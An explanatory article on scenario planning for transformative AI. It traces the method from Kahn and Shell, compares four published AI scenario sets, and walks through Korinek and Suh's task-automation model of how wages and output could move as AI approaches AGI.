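# Scenario planning for transformative AI: methods, economic scenarios, and planning before and after AGI

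## What scenario planning is and why it is applied to AI

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when the future is uncertain. Planners describe several possible futures in enough detail that people can argue with them, then ask how a decision would turn out in each. American military strategists developed the method after the Second World War, and the oil company Shell adopted it around 1970. Since 2023, economists, think tanks, the International Monetary Fund and AI companies have used it to prepare for artificial intelligence that could do most human work.

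### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, used to test decisions rather than to predict. A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and people can later score it. For example, "US unemployment will average 4.5 percent in 2030" is a forecast, and so is "there is a one in ten chance that it will pass 8 percent." In a scenario, AI systems might take over most routine office work in 2028, firms stop hiring graduates, laid-off staff compete for jobs in care and construction, and unemployment reach 9 percent in 2030 while output grows fast. Another scenario might have the same AI systems but 4 percent unemployment, because firms were slow to reorganise around them. (All these figures are invented.) Scoring either scenario in 2031 would be of little use, but a labour ministry can use them today to check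 whether its unemployment insurance would stay solvent in both.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on the model for estimating them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research institute RAND, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Suppose that in one economist's model, displaced office workers move into new occupations within two years, as they did after earlier technologies, and unemployment is 4 percent. In another economist's model, AI does the work in the new occupations too, and unemployment is 9 percent. Averaging the two gives 6.5 percent, which neither model supports, so nobody has a reason to plan for it.

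For such cases RAND recommends a robust policy, one that does acceptably in every scenario considered, even if it is the best in none. To develop one, analysts start with a proposed strategy, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. RAND's Robert Lempert contrasts this with the usual sequence, "predict then act."

People come to trust forecasts because they tend to work while the world stays much the same. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), an account of Shell's planning by the man who led it, reprints a forecast for the 1970s that a *Harvard Business Review* panel of executives made when the decade had barely begun. The panel thought unemployment might average close to 5.5 percent and that recessions would stay mild, probably no worse than that of 1960–61. The oil shock followed, and unemployment rose from 4.9 to 8.5 percent between 1973 and 1975, according to Resources' *Reflections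 on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*. Even a fairly good forecast of the decade's average would not have warned an employer of that rise.

### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, studied thermonuclear war, which nobody had fought. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, his book *On Thermonuclear War* treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory. But theory could not supply the case histories that students of ordinary war rely on, so in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) Kahn proposed inventing them. He described a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged," and valued scenarios partly because they force analysts to work through details they could skip when reasoning abstractly. He denied that scenarios were a device for prediction, and warned against keeping only to the plausible and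 conventional, since history often takes a course that observers would have thought absurd beforehand.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and set up the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history of British energy policy that draws on Pierre Wack's papers. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) notes that a similar practice, with more emphasis on what ought to happen, developed in France at about the same time. Shell then planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Ted Newland, a Shell executive, began long-term studies in London in 1965, and Wack joined him there in 1971.

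Shell's directors found nothing to act on in the early scenarios from 1971, which varied the obvious unknowns, such as economic growth, the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge, and competition from coal and nuclear power. So the planners went through the producing countries one at a time and asked what each would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more from oil than its government could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink later in the decade, so it had a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. Demand was rising on the assumption that some country would keep pumping, but Wack reports that the planners found none with both ample reserves and an ample need for the money.

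In September 1972 the planners showed the directors a group of scenarios in which supply broke down around 1975, when the producers and the oil companies were to renegotiate their price agreement. They also presented scenarios in which supply held. One of these showed the directors how much their existing plans depended on luck, because it required what the team called three miracles: large oil finds in every province at once, producers content to run down their reserves for cash in the bank, and no war or accident in a system with no spare capacity.

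Shell's planners got the cause and direction of the oil price rise right but missed its date and scale. Arab producers imposed the embargo in October 1973, about two years earlier than the planners had supposed. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist just after the embargo began, notes in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. The actual price rose from $2.90 before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974, according to Federal Reserve History's *Oil Shock of 1973-74*. Shell also drew at least one expensive conclusion from the early scenarios, which encouraged investment in nuclear power. In 1973 it bought half of a reactor business, which it gave up in 1981 after deciding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

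Accounts differ on how much the exercise changed Shell. Wack admits that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. Turnbull reports historian Bretton Fosbrook's view that the famous story owes more to business schools than to business history, though Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that the work did influence Shell. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) argues that Shell used the scenarios to persuade governments, the public and its own managers that the future of oil needed multinational companies and had no fixed limits. A scenario can be a tool of advocacy even when its author disclaims any prediction, which is relevant to scenarios written by companies that sell AI.

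### The steps of an exercise

Scenario planning has no agreed procedure. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos." But most exercises are similar, because Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government estimate that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or adapted Shell's process. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a recent exercise about AI and jobs that shows the usual steps. It concerns Unum Limited, a British insurer that provides income protection and other employee benefits to more than 2.8 million people.

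Scenario planning starts from a decision. At Unum, managers had to give their board a draft strategy for 2030 by May 2025. Before imagining other futures, the strategy team wrote down the one that executives already took for granted, which Ramirez and colleagues call the "ghost scenario." It mostly extrapolated current trends, with AI moderately disrupting employment.

Planners next identify the driving forces, which are the factors outside the organisation that will shape the result. Unum's team listed 15 topics, from the state of public healthcare to employment in companies that run on AI. Planners then try to separate what is already settled from what is still open. Wack explained the difference with monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that, so no one needs a scenario to find out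 whether it is coming. An ageing population is settled in the same way, at least over ten years, while the effect of AI on hiring is still open.

The planners pick the few open questions that matter most to the decision, called the critical uncertainties. Unum chose two: whether AI would mainly displace existing jobs or create skilled new ones, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. These make sense for a firm whose products depend on people having employers and sit alongside state benefits, but a supermarket would have chosen different ones.

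Then they build a small set of scenarios. At a one-day workshop, Unum gave groups of staff and outsiders cards with opposite claims, such as AI creating high-skilled jobs and AI causing widespread displacement, and asked them to work out a chain of events that could lead to each set of outcomes by 2040. The team merged the chains that overlapped and kept three alternatives to the ghost scenario. In this tradition a scenario has to be plausible, but planners don't assign it a probability. The number of scenarios also matters, and Wilkinson and Kupers describe how Shell reduced it over time. The company began with six or seven, which were too many to remember. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 Shell normally wrote two.

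The purpose of scenario planning is to test options. Unum's executives reviewed their strategic choices under each scenario, looking for risks and opportunities. In 1973, Shell's planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive when expected. This test also suits AI. A government considering rebuilding its tax system for an economy with little paid work could ask how much it would regret doing so if that economy arrived years late.

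Last, the planners agree on which signs would suggest that one future is arriving rather than another, and on what they will do if they see them. An insurer in Unum's position might track vacancies for junior office staff or the number of employees each corporate client covers. Without this step, a robust policy easily becomes a fixed one, whereas RAND wants policies designed from the start to adjust as information comes in.

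### Why AI attracted the method

Kahn had no nuclear wars to study, and people planning for AI have much the same problem. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has reviewed scenario methods for AI, points out that many of the largest questions about AI have no clear set of similar events. The most common comparison is the Industrial Revolution, which is a single case.

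Expert opinion has not filled the gap. The review quotes a large survey of AI researchers whose report cautions against treating the answers as a reliable guide, because respondents differed widely and their answers shifted with the wording of the questions. By one analysis, the crowd's predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, though other analysts have judged the site's record on AI more favorably. The Forecasting Research Institute then paid subject experts and "superforecasters," people with outstanding forecasting records on other topics, to persuade one another. After months of debate, the groups' estimates of AI risk had not converged. These results predate today's AI systems, and the last concerns extinction rather than wages, so they are better evidence that the disagreement persists than of what any expert believes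 now.

The argument continues in 2026, including over what to do. One camp in the United States wants the country to win a race to advanced AI, and another wants to restrict the pace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take neither position and recommend measures to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops. They propose this policy, which is robust in the sense above, because they do not want to stake national security on one account of AI's future.

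Convergence Analysis treats scenario planning and forecasting as complementary. Most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so choosing a strategy requires judging which scenarios are more likely. The scenarios help identify which questions forecasters need to answer. The economist Anton Korinek's 2023 article, an early example of scenario planning for AI, varied only the arrival date of AGI.

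### What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work tasks people can do. Some definitions are less demanding. Google DeepMind's "competent" level, for example, requires only that a system outperform at least half of skilled adults. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The two terms overlap, but AI could be transformative without being AGI. Convergence Analysis's examples include narrow systems that make energy abundant and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent.

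The effects of such a system also depend on diffusion, the process by which firms and governments start using AI for what it can do. If AI could handle 50 of the 100 tasks in an accounts department and the firm uses it for 10, people who agree entirely about the technology can still disagree about when the firm will use it for the other 40.

Three further terms come from economics:

- The **labour share** is the part of national income paid for work. US models commonly put it at about 60 percent, so that of every $100 of income $60 goes to workers and $40 to the owners of capital. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, the $60 may shrink even while the total grows.
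- **Total factor productivity (TFP)** is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress. A bakery that goes from 100 loaves to 102 with the same staff and the same ovens has raised its TFP by 2 percent.
- The **elasticity of substitution** measures how readily one input or task replaces another when relative prices change. Suppose wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms cut the amount of labour they use per machine by about 5 percent; with an elasticity of 2, by nearer 20 percent.

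Elasticity is the least familiar of the three, and much depends on it. When it is below one, the scarce input limits how much the others can add to output. If AI can draft a thousand contracts an hour but a lawyer must still read each one, the firm's output depends on how fast the lawyer reads, and the lawyer's time becomes more valuable. If AI can also read the contracts, the firm no longer has that limit, and the lawyer may lose their wage.

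## How sets of AI scenarios are built

Unum's planners started with 15 topics and finished with three alternatives to the future their executives expected. The same topics could have led to two scenarios, or ten. Most planners use one of two techniques: they cross two uncertainties in a grid, or they list many uncertainties, combine them in every possible way and discard the combinations that contradict themselves. Expert judgement decides the result in both cases, but the second technique leaves a fuller record of where experts used it.

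### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest sets vary only one thing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario for how hard it will be to make AI safe, for example. To build a grid, planners take two critical uncertainties and name two extremes for each, which gives four scenarios, one for each combination.

Unum built its scenarios from chains of events, but its two critical uncertainties, whether AI displaces or creates jobs and how much the government intervenes, would also make a grid. If AI displaces jobs and the government does little, Unum has fewer employees to insure, though those who remain worry more about their income. If AI displaces jobs and the government intervenes, state benefits may replace what Unum sells. If AI creates skilled jobs and the government stays out, Unum's market grows. If AI creates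 jobs and the government still intervenes, it might make employers provide cover.

A board can remember four scenarios, but the writers have to decide everything that is not on an axis of the grid. Unum's grid doesn't specify whether the change takes three years or fifteen, so the writers would have to pick a speed, probably the same one for all four scenarios. The axes should also be able to vary independently. If mass job losses nearly always push governments to act, a scenario with job losses and no intervention is close to impossible, but planners may still write one because the grid has a space for it.

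Corin Katzke's 2024 review for Convergence Analysis gives an example of how a grid can show interactions between two questions that separate lists don't. It crosses Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe with three possibilities for AGI (business as usual, arrival in about 20 years, or arrival in about five), which makes nine scenarios. Considered alone, 20 years looks better than five because it leaves more time to prepare. But if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, five years might be better because the benefits would come sooner.

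### Listing every combination

In morphological analysis, planners list the features of the future that could turn out in more than one way, called parameters, and the values each could take. They then form every combination of values and delete the inconsistent combinations.

Suppose a finance ministry that gets most of its revenue from wage taxes wants to know whether it could still pay for public services in 2040. It chooses three parameters and gives each two possible values. AGI arrives either by 2030 or not before 2040, firms adopt new AI either within three years or in fifteen, and the systems that matter are owned either by three companies or by thousands of firms and people. Combining these values gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios.

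| Future | AGI | Diffusion | Owners | Wage taxes by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | Fast | Few | Collapse; three companies hold the profits |
| 2 | Early | Fast | Many | Collapse; thousands of owners share the profits |
| 3 | Early | Slow | Few | Fall through the 2030s |
| 4 | Early | Slow | Many | Fall through the 2030s |
| 5 | Late | Fast | Few | Fall somewhat; three companies gain |
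| 6 | Late | Fast | Many | Fall somewhat; many owners gain |
| 7 | Late | Slow | Few | Hold up |
| 8 | Late | Slow | Many | Hold up |

The ministry's experts now check each of the 12 pairs of values, such as "AGI early" and "many owners," for consistency. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which uses this method for scenarios a thousand years ahead, has a typical scale. Each pair gets a score from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high), and pairs that score below 2 are rejected. Suppose the experts give "AGI early" and "many owners" a 1 because only a few companies could pay for the computing power to build AGI so soon. The ministry then rejects futures 2 and 4, which both contain that pair. Futures 7 and 8 differ too little to matter to the ministry, so it merges them, leaving five scenarios.

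One low score removed a quarter of the set, including the ministry's hardest case, future 2, in which the wage taxes are gone and there is no giant company to tax instead. An expert who expected freely downloadable models to stay close behind the best ones would have scored the pair higher and kept it. Because the ministry recorded its scores, that expert can at least find this one and dispute it.

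### When there are too many futures

Real problems have more than three parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than eighteen years to read nonstop at one a minute. The number of pairs grows much more slowly. Those ten parameters have only 1,125 pairs of values, which a panel could check in a few days. But checking pairs misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined, and thousands of combinations may remain.

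Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through whole combinations at roughly four to six parameters. The review describes how Hua and Belfield reached this limit when they studied whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They had 486 combinations, so they mostly asked how each parameter would affect enforcement on its own. Taking parameters one at a time keeps the work manageable but misses how they interact. In the ministry's example, ownership determines whom to tax if AGI is early and diffusion is fast, but it hardly matters if AGI is late and diffusion is slow.

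Other researchers drop the implausible combinations, as the ministry did, or cluster the combinations that experts think belong together. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the chance of a catastrophe. Katzke considers that approach fragile because it takes a lot of work to get right and a diagram of causes is unlikely to capture something so complex and new.

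The review belongs to AI Clarity, a research programme that Convergence Analysis set out in 2024. The group planned to collect published AI scenarios, identify the parameters on which they differ, generate further combinations, and then test proposed strategies against the whole collection. It gave priority to futures in which transformative AI arrives within ten years, because society would have the least time to adapt. Its agenda also lists the risk that a detailed enough scenario could show developers a faster route to dangerous AI, or attract investment to it, a risk that few scenario planners face. The group therefore planned to withhold sensitive technical details.

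### How four projects chose their scenarios

Four published sets of AI scenarios differ in how the researchers chose the scenarios. *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) clusters the answers to an expert survey. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses morphological analysis. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid built around geopolitics. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

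| Project | Participants | What varies | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | Surveyed experts | 14 parameters, from AI's capability to corporate governance | Balancing Act; Accelerating Change; Shadow Intelligent Networks; Emergence |
| Özcan and colleagues | 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry | Nine yes-or-no parameters | Plateau; Big AI; Diplomacy; Arms Race; Takeoff (two endings each) |
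| Pavel and colleagues | 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts | One leading developer or several; who gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; Cold War 2; The Wild Frontier; The Corked Bottle; The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage; The AGI Coup; Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | Pace of progress; controllability; number of leading developers | AI Stall; Precarious Precipice; Hypercompetition; Hyperpower; Rogue ASI |

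Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters with 47 possible values in total, which can be combined in 15,116,544 ways. They asked experts how each parameter would turn out, then used a computer to find the four clusters that best captured the answers. Katzke objects that such scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. Clustering also favours what many respondents already expect, whereas Kahn wanted scenarios partly to get away from the conventional view. A future that only two respondents took seriously would probably not form a cluster.

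The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine that it judged to be mostly independent of one another. It defined each strictly enough to answer yes or no. "Automated AI R&D," for example, means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The staff then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that contradicted one another, and discarded the combinations containing them. They published their reasons for four of these exclusions, which alone would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. They made the largest proportional cut last, when they merged combinations whose differences would not change a policymaker's decision, leaving about ten storylines.

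The experts' comments on drafts changed at least one outcome. Staff at the Centre for Future Generations had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. The experts suggested that a long standoff was also possible, so the Arms Race scenario has both endings. The centre considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it. Its main conclusions in *The future of AI* are that a future without disruption is unlikely, and that countries need stronger cybersecurity, economic structures and institutions whichever scenario occurs.

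Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, which leaves out manual work. The definition can affect the advice. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in RAND's crisis games who thought AGI would reward whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. Pavel and colleagues looked for the most consequential futures rather than the most probable. One axis of their grid is whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The other has four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

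They concede that the two axes are not fully independent. The second axis is also a result, which a scenario is meant to work out, and I think this would be a further problem if the method were used to test causes. The grid puts all four outcomes under both degrees of centralisation, so it can't be evidence for their main finding that centralisation is perhaps the most important influence on who gains. The support has to come from the interviews, in which experts regularly raised the point.

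The Ottawa workshop considered five rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers, which make 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five, favouring extreme futures because governments neglect them. They left out futures in which AI is at about human level in 2030, arguing that developers could run many copies at high speed and would soon have superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability at most or all mental tasks. The set therefore has no scenario for a long period with human-level AI, which could happen if they are wrong. In two of the five scenarios, people control a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this is highly unlikely, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

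Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly conclude that governments should prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They divide policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets," which guard against the worst of a particular one. Retraining displaced workers is a no-regrets measure, while a new system for distributing income is a necessary bet that guards against extreme job losses. The conventional approach is to carry out the no-regrets measures and only prepare the necessary bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to start on both at once, since the stakes are high and the costs relatively modest. But some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them all without being able to carry them all out fully. For example, the bet for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory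 barriers, while one for Precarious Precipice is to agree on international limits to adoption, if needed.

### Who picks the axes

Scenario builders usually rely on small groups they select themselves, so the ratings can reflect the majority view or group dynamics, as *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) points out. The Centre for Future Generations excluded industry to stay independent of commercial interests, while the Ottawa workshop invited industry representatives. Pavel and colleagues warn that their scenarios may lean towards technical questions because they interviewed mainly AI experts.

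The groups also overlap. Cass-Beggs and da Mota both sat on the Centre for Future Generations' panel, along with people from RAND, Convergence Analysis and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027. Three of the four projects made the number or lead of top developers a central variable, but their agreement is weaker evidence of its importance than if the groups had been unconnected.

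*AI-Simulated Expert Panels* proposes using AI to play the experts and give written reasons at each step, so that planners can rerun the exercise with a different panel. Planners could then easily check how much the result depends on the panel. Someone would still have to decide which experts to simulate.

### Which futures drop out

Scenario builders sometimes leave out futures for reasons that have little to do with plausibility. Pavel and colleagues first showed their interviewees a scenario called "New Renaissance," in which AGI develops under strict controls and science flourishes. They left it out of their final eight, which differ mainly in what happens to American power. They also considered a future in which AGI strengthens both the United States and its rivals relative to everyone else, but merged it into other scenarios because one side usually gains more. A planner in Brazil or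 Kenya might have kept it as a separate scenario.

The Centre for Future Generations left out scenarios in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, though it did not think the omitted outcome unlikely. It also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until it brought explosive gains. Pavel and colleagues argue that governments' beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive a conflict regardless of what the systems can do, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

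Diffusion is the most important omission for anyone planning for jobs and wages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats it as one of three main points of disagreement about AGI, along with what current methods can achieve and how suddenly capabilities will grow. Yet the Centre for Future Generations classed rapid uptake and job loss as "downstream," meaning they follow largely from other parameters, and dropped both from its core list. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also mostly left aside the rate of adoption, but participants who discussed the AI Stall scenario then concluded that adoption would be the main driver of change in it. When diffusion is a parameter, as in the ministry's example, scenarios with the same AI can show wage tax revenue either collapsing or declining slowly.

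These choices also mean that the number of scenarios containing an outcome does not measure how likely it is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) illustrates this with a list of two futures that contain transformative AGI and 20 that do not. A reader counting them might infer a 9 percent chance of transformative AGI, but if the list divided the AGI futures more finely and the others less, the same method would give 91 percent. In the Ottawa workshop, superintelligence appears in six of the 30 combinations (20 percent) but in three of the five chosen scenarios (60 percent), because the organisers wanted to discuss it.

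### Whether business as usual belongs in the set

Korinek's 2023 article includes a business-as-usual scenario, but the Centre for Future Generations says there is no such scenario, because even widespread use of existing AI can change work and institutions. They disagree partly because Korinek, whose scenarios vary the arrival of AGI, uses the term for the technology, while the centre uses it for society. The centre's Plateau scenario, in which AI hits technical limits and firms adopt it gradually, is fairly close to business as usual for the technology.

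The argument for leaving out the middle scenario is that people treat it as the best guess, as Shell's managers did. Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They add that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

That is true of better cyber defences, but less true of a tax system rebuilt for an economy with little paid work. If every scenario contains an upheaval, almost any preparation for upheaval will look worthwhile, so the set needs something like Shell's phantom scenarios.

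AI Stall is a good example of a low-progress scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it unlikely but include it as a lower bound. In it, AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026. Businesses still reorganise around the AI they have, some workers lose their jobs, and demand for retraining and income support rises but remains manageable. The ministry could use such a scenario to estimate what its reforms would cost if they proved premature, without assuming that everything else had stayed the same.

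## Growth theory: Korinek's three scenarios and the model behind them

The four projects compared above relied on experts to decide which futures make sense. Economists can also derive scenarios from a model. They write down how output depends on workers and machines, change an assumption about AI, and calculate what happens to growth and wages. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia used such a model for the three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023). The article appeared in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *Finance & Development*, but gives his own view rather than the Fund's policy.

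### Three scenarios and the question between them

In the first scenario, business as usual, AI raises productivity and takes over some mental work, and the workers it displaces find new jobs that are, on average, more productive. In the second, AI improves gradually until it can do all human work after 20 years. In the third, this takes five years. Counting from the article's publication, AGI would arrive at the end of 2043 in the second scenario and at the end of 2028 in the third. These timelines match the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The article first defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task, but the scenarios require it to do every kind of work, which would include manual work.

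Korinek put the probability of each scenario above 10 percent and said he was highly uncertain. Business as usual could therefore have been at 15 percent or at 75, but his argument required only that no scenario was safe to ignore. With experts so divided, he argued, governments should spread their preparations across the scenarios, as an investor spreads money across assets. They should test their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules against all three, and might introduce a small basic income that they could scale up if necessary.

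The business-as-usual scenario assumes that there is no upper limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, so workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. The other two scenarios assume that there is a limit and that machines will eventually reach it. Korinek takes this possibility seriously because the brain is a physical system that processes information, so its capacity must be finite. On this view, emotions and intuition are also results of computation in the brain, so the limit would apply to them too.

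### Tasks ranked by computation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) set out the model behind the scenarios. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide and noticing that a student looks confused. They argue that at this level, new jobs contain no new tasks. Prompt engineering was a new occupation, but it consists of writing, reading and deciding whether to try again, which people already did.

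They then rank the tasks by how much computation machines need for them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot, even though people find it easy. At any time, machines can do every task up to an automation frontier, and only people can do the rest. The frontier rises exponentially, much as computing power has. Chip performance has doubled about every two years, and the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months.

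The production function combines the tasks into total output, Y:

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y(i) is the amount of task i that the economy performs, Φ is the distribution of tasks by complexity, and A is the general level of technology. Below the frontier, capital and labour can replace each other one for one, so y(i) = k(i) + l(i). Above it, y(i) = l(i), because only labour can perform the task. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so the scarcest tasks limit total output.

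### When labour stops being scarce

Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do (Korinek and Suh write this as Φ(I)), K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. While labour is scarce, firms use people only for the tasks that machines cannot do. Each automated task then gets K/F units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−F) units of labour. Labour stays scarce as long as K/F is larger than L/(1−F), or equivalently, F is below K/(K+L).

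Suppose capital K is 3 and labour L is 1, so the threshold is 3/4. When machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets 6 units of capital and each human task gets 2 units of labour. An extra worker then adds more to output than an extra machine, so the wage is higher than the return on capital. When machines can do three quarters of the tasks, both numbers are 4 and the wage equals the return on capital. If automation continues, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, and some go back to tasks that machines can also do. In those tasks a worker adds as much as a machine, so the wage stays equal to the return on capital.

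If capital grows to 9, the threshold rises to 9/10, or 0.9. The elasticity affects wages before the threshold is reached, but not the threshold itself. When σ is 0.5, as in the main simulations, the production function simplifies to Y = A ÷ [F²/K + (1−F)²/L] as long as labour is scarce. The table uses this formula with A and L set to 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output (K = 3) | Wage (K = 3) | Labour share (K = 3) | Wage (K = 9) |
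|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% | 3.24 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 90% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 1.00 |

With K at 3, the wage peaks when machines can do half the tasks and has fallen by more than half by the time they can do three quarters. Between those two points, output rises by a third. Automation raises wages by replacing scarce labour with plentiful capital in some tasks, which makes the economy more productive and increases the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by pushing the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which reduces the value of each worker's labour. As automation spreads, the first effect shrinks because capital is spread more thinly, and the second grows because fewer human tasks remain, so wages can fall long before machines can do everything.

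Wages can also fall suddenly. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of only 0.2. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before that share reaches 91 percent. Anyone extrapolating from the early rise would wrongly expect automation to keep raising wages.

### The race between automation and capital

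So far capital has been fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more. More capital makes labour scarcer again, as the last column of the table shows. When machines can do 75 percent of tasks, the wage is 1 if capital is 3 and 4 if capital is 9. Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation.

For the scenario in which task complexity has no limit, Korinek and Suh assume a distribution with an endless tail of harder tasks. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and the thicker the tail, the smaller the fraction. With their parameters, wages eventually grow twice as fast as the human tasks disappear, as long as no more than 9 percent disappear each year. If 1 percent disappear each year, for example, wages grow by 2 percent. Above 9 percent, investment starts to fall behind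 automation. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and above 18 percent they drop to the return on capital and stay there.

Wages can collapse even if human tasks are endlessly complex and some always remain for people, though the 2023 article might suggest otherwise. This happens if the tail of complex tasks is thin and machines move through it too fast. In their National Bureau of Economic Research abstract, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

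If task complexity has a limit, saving more can only postpone the collapse in wages, because once machines can do every task, a worker's labor is worth the same as a unit of capital, however much capital there is.

### Four simulated futures

The simulations start with machines able to do about 61 percent of tasks and a labour share of 66 percent. Given the initial capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh simulate the three scenarios from the article and add a fourth, in which AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of tasks that it cannot do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

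| Simulation | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year | Grow at nearly the same rate as output |
| AGI in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink fast, then slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

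Output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual. In the two AGI scenarios, growth eventually reaches 18 percent because the economy can expand as fast as it can build machines. With the paper's parameters, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5.

The fourth case is the most awkward for a government. In year five, wages are at their lowest both in this case and in the five-year AGI scenario. They start to recover about four years later in the fourth case but never recover in the AGI scenario. A temporary income scheme would be adequate in the fourth case but a serious mistake in the AGI scenario. The government could not tell from falling wages which scenario it was in. It would have to know whether AI could soon do the remaining tasks.

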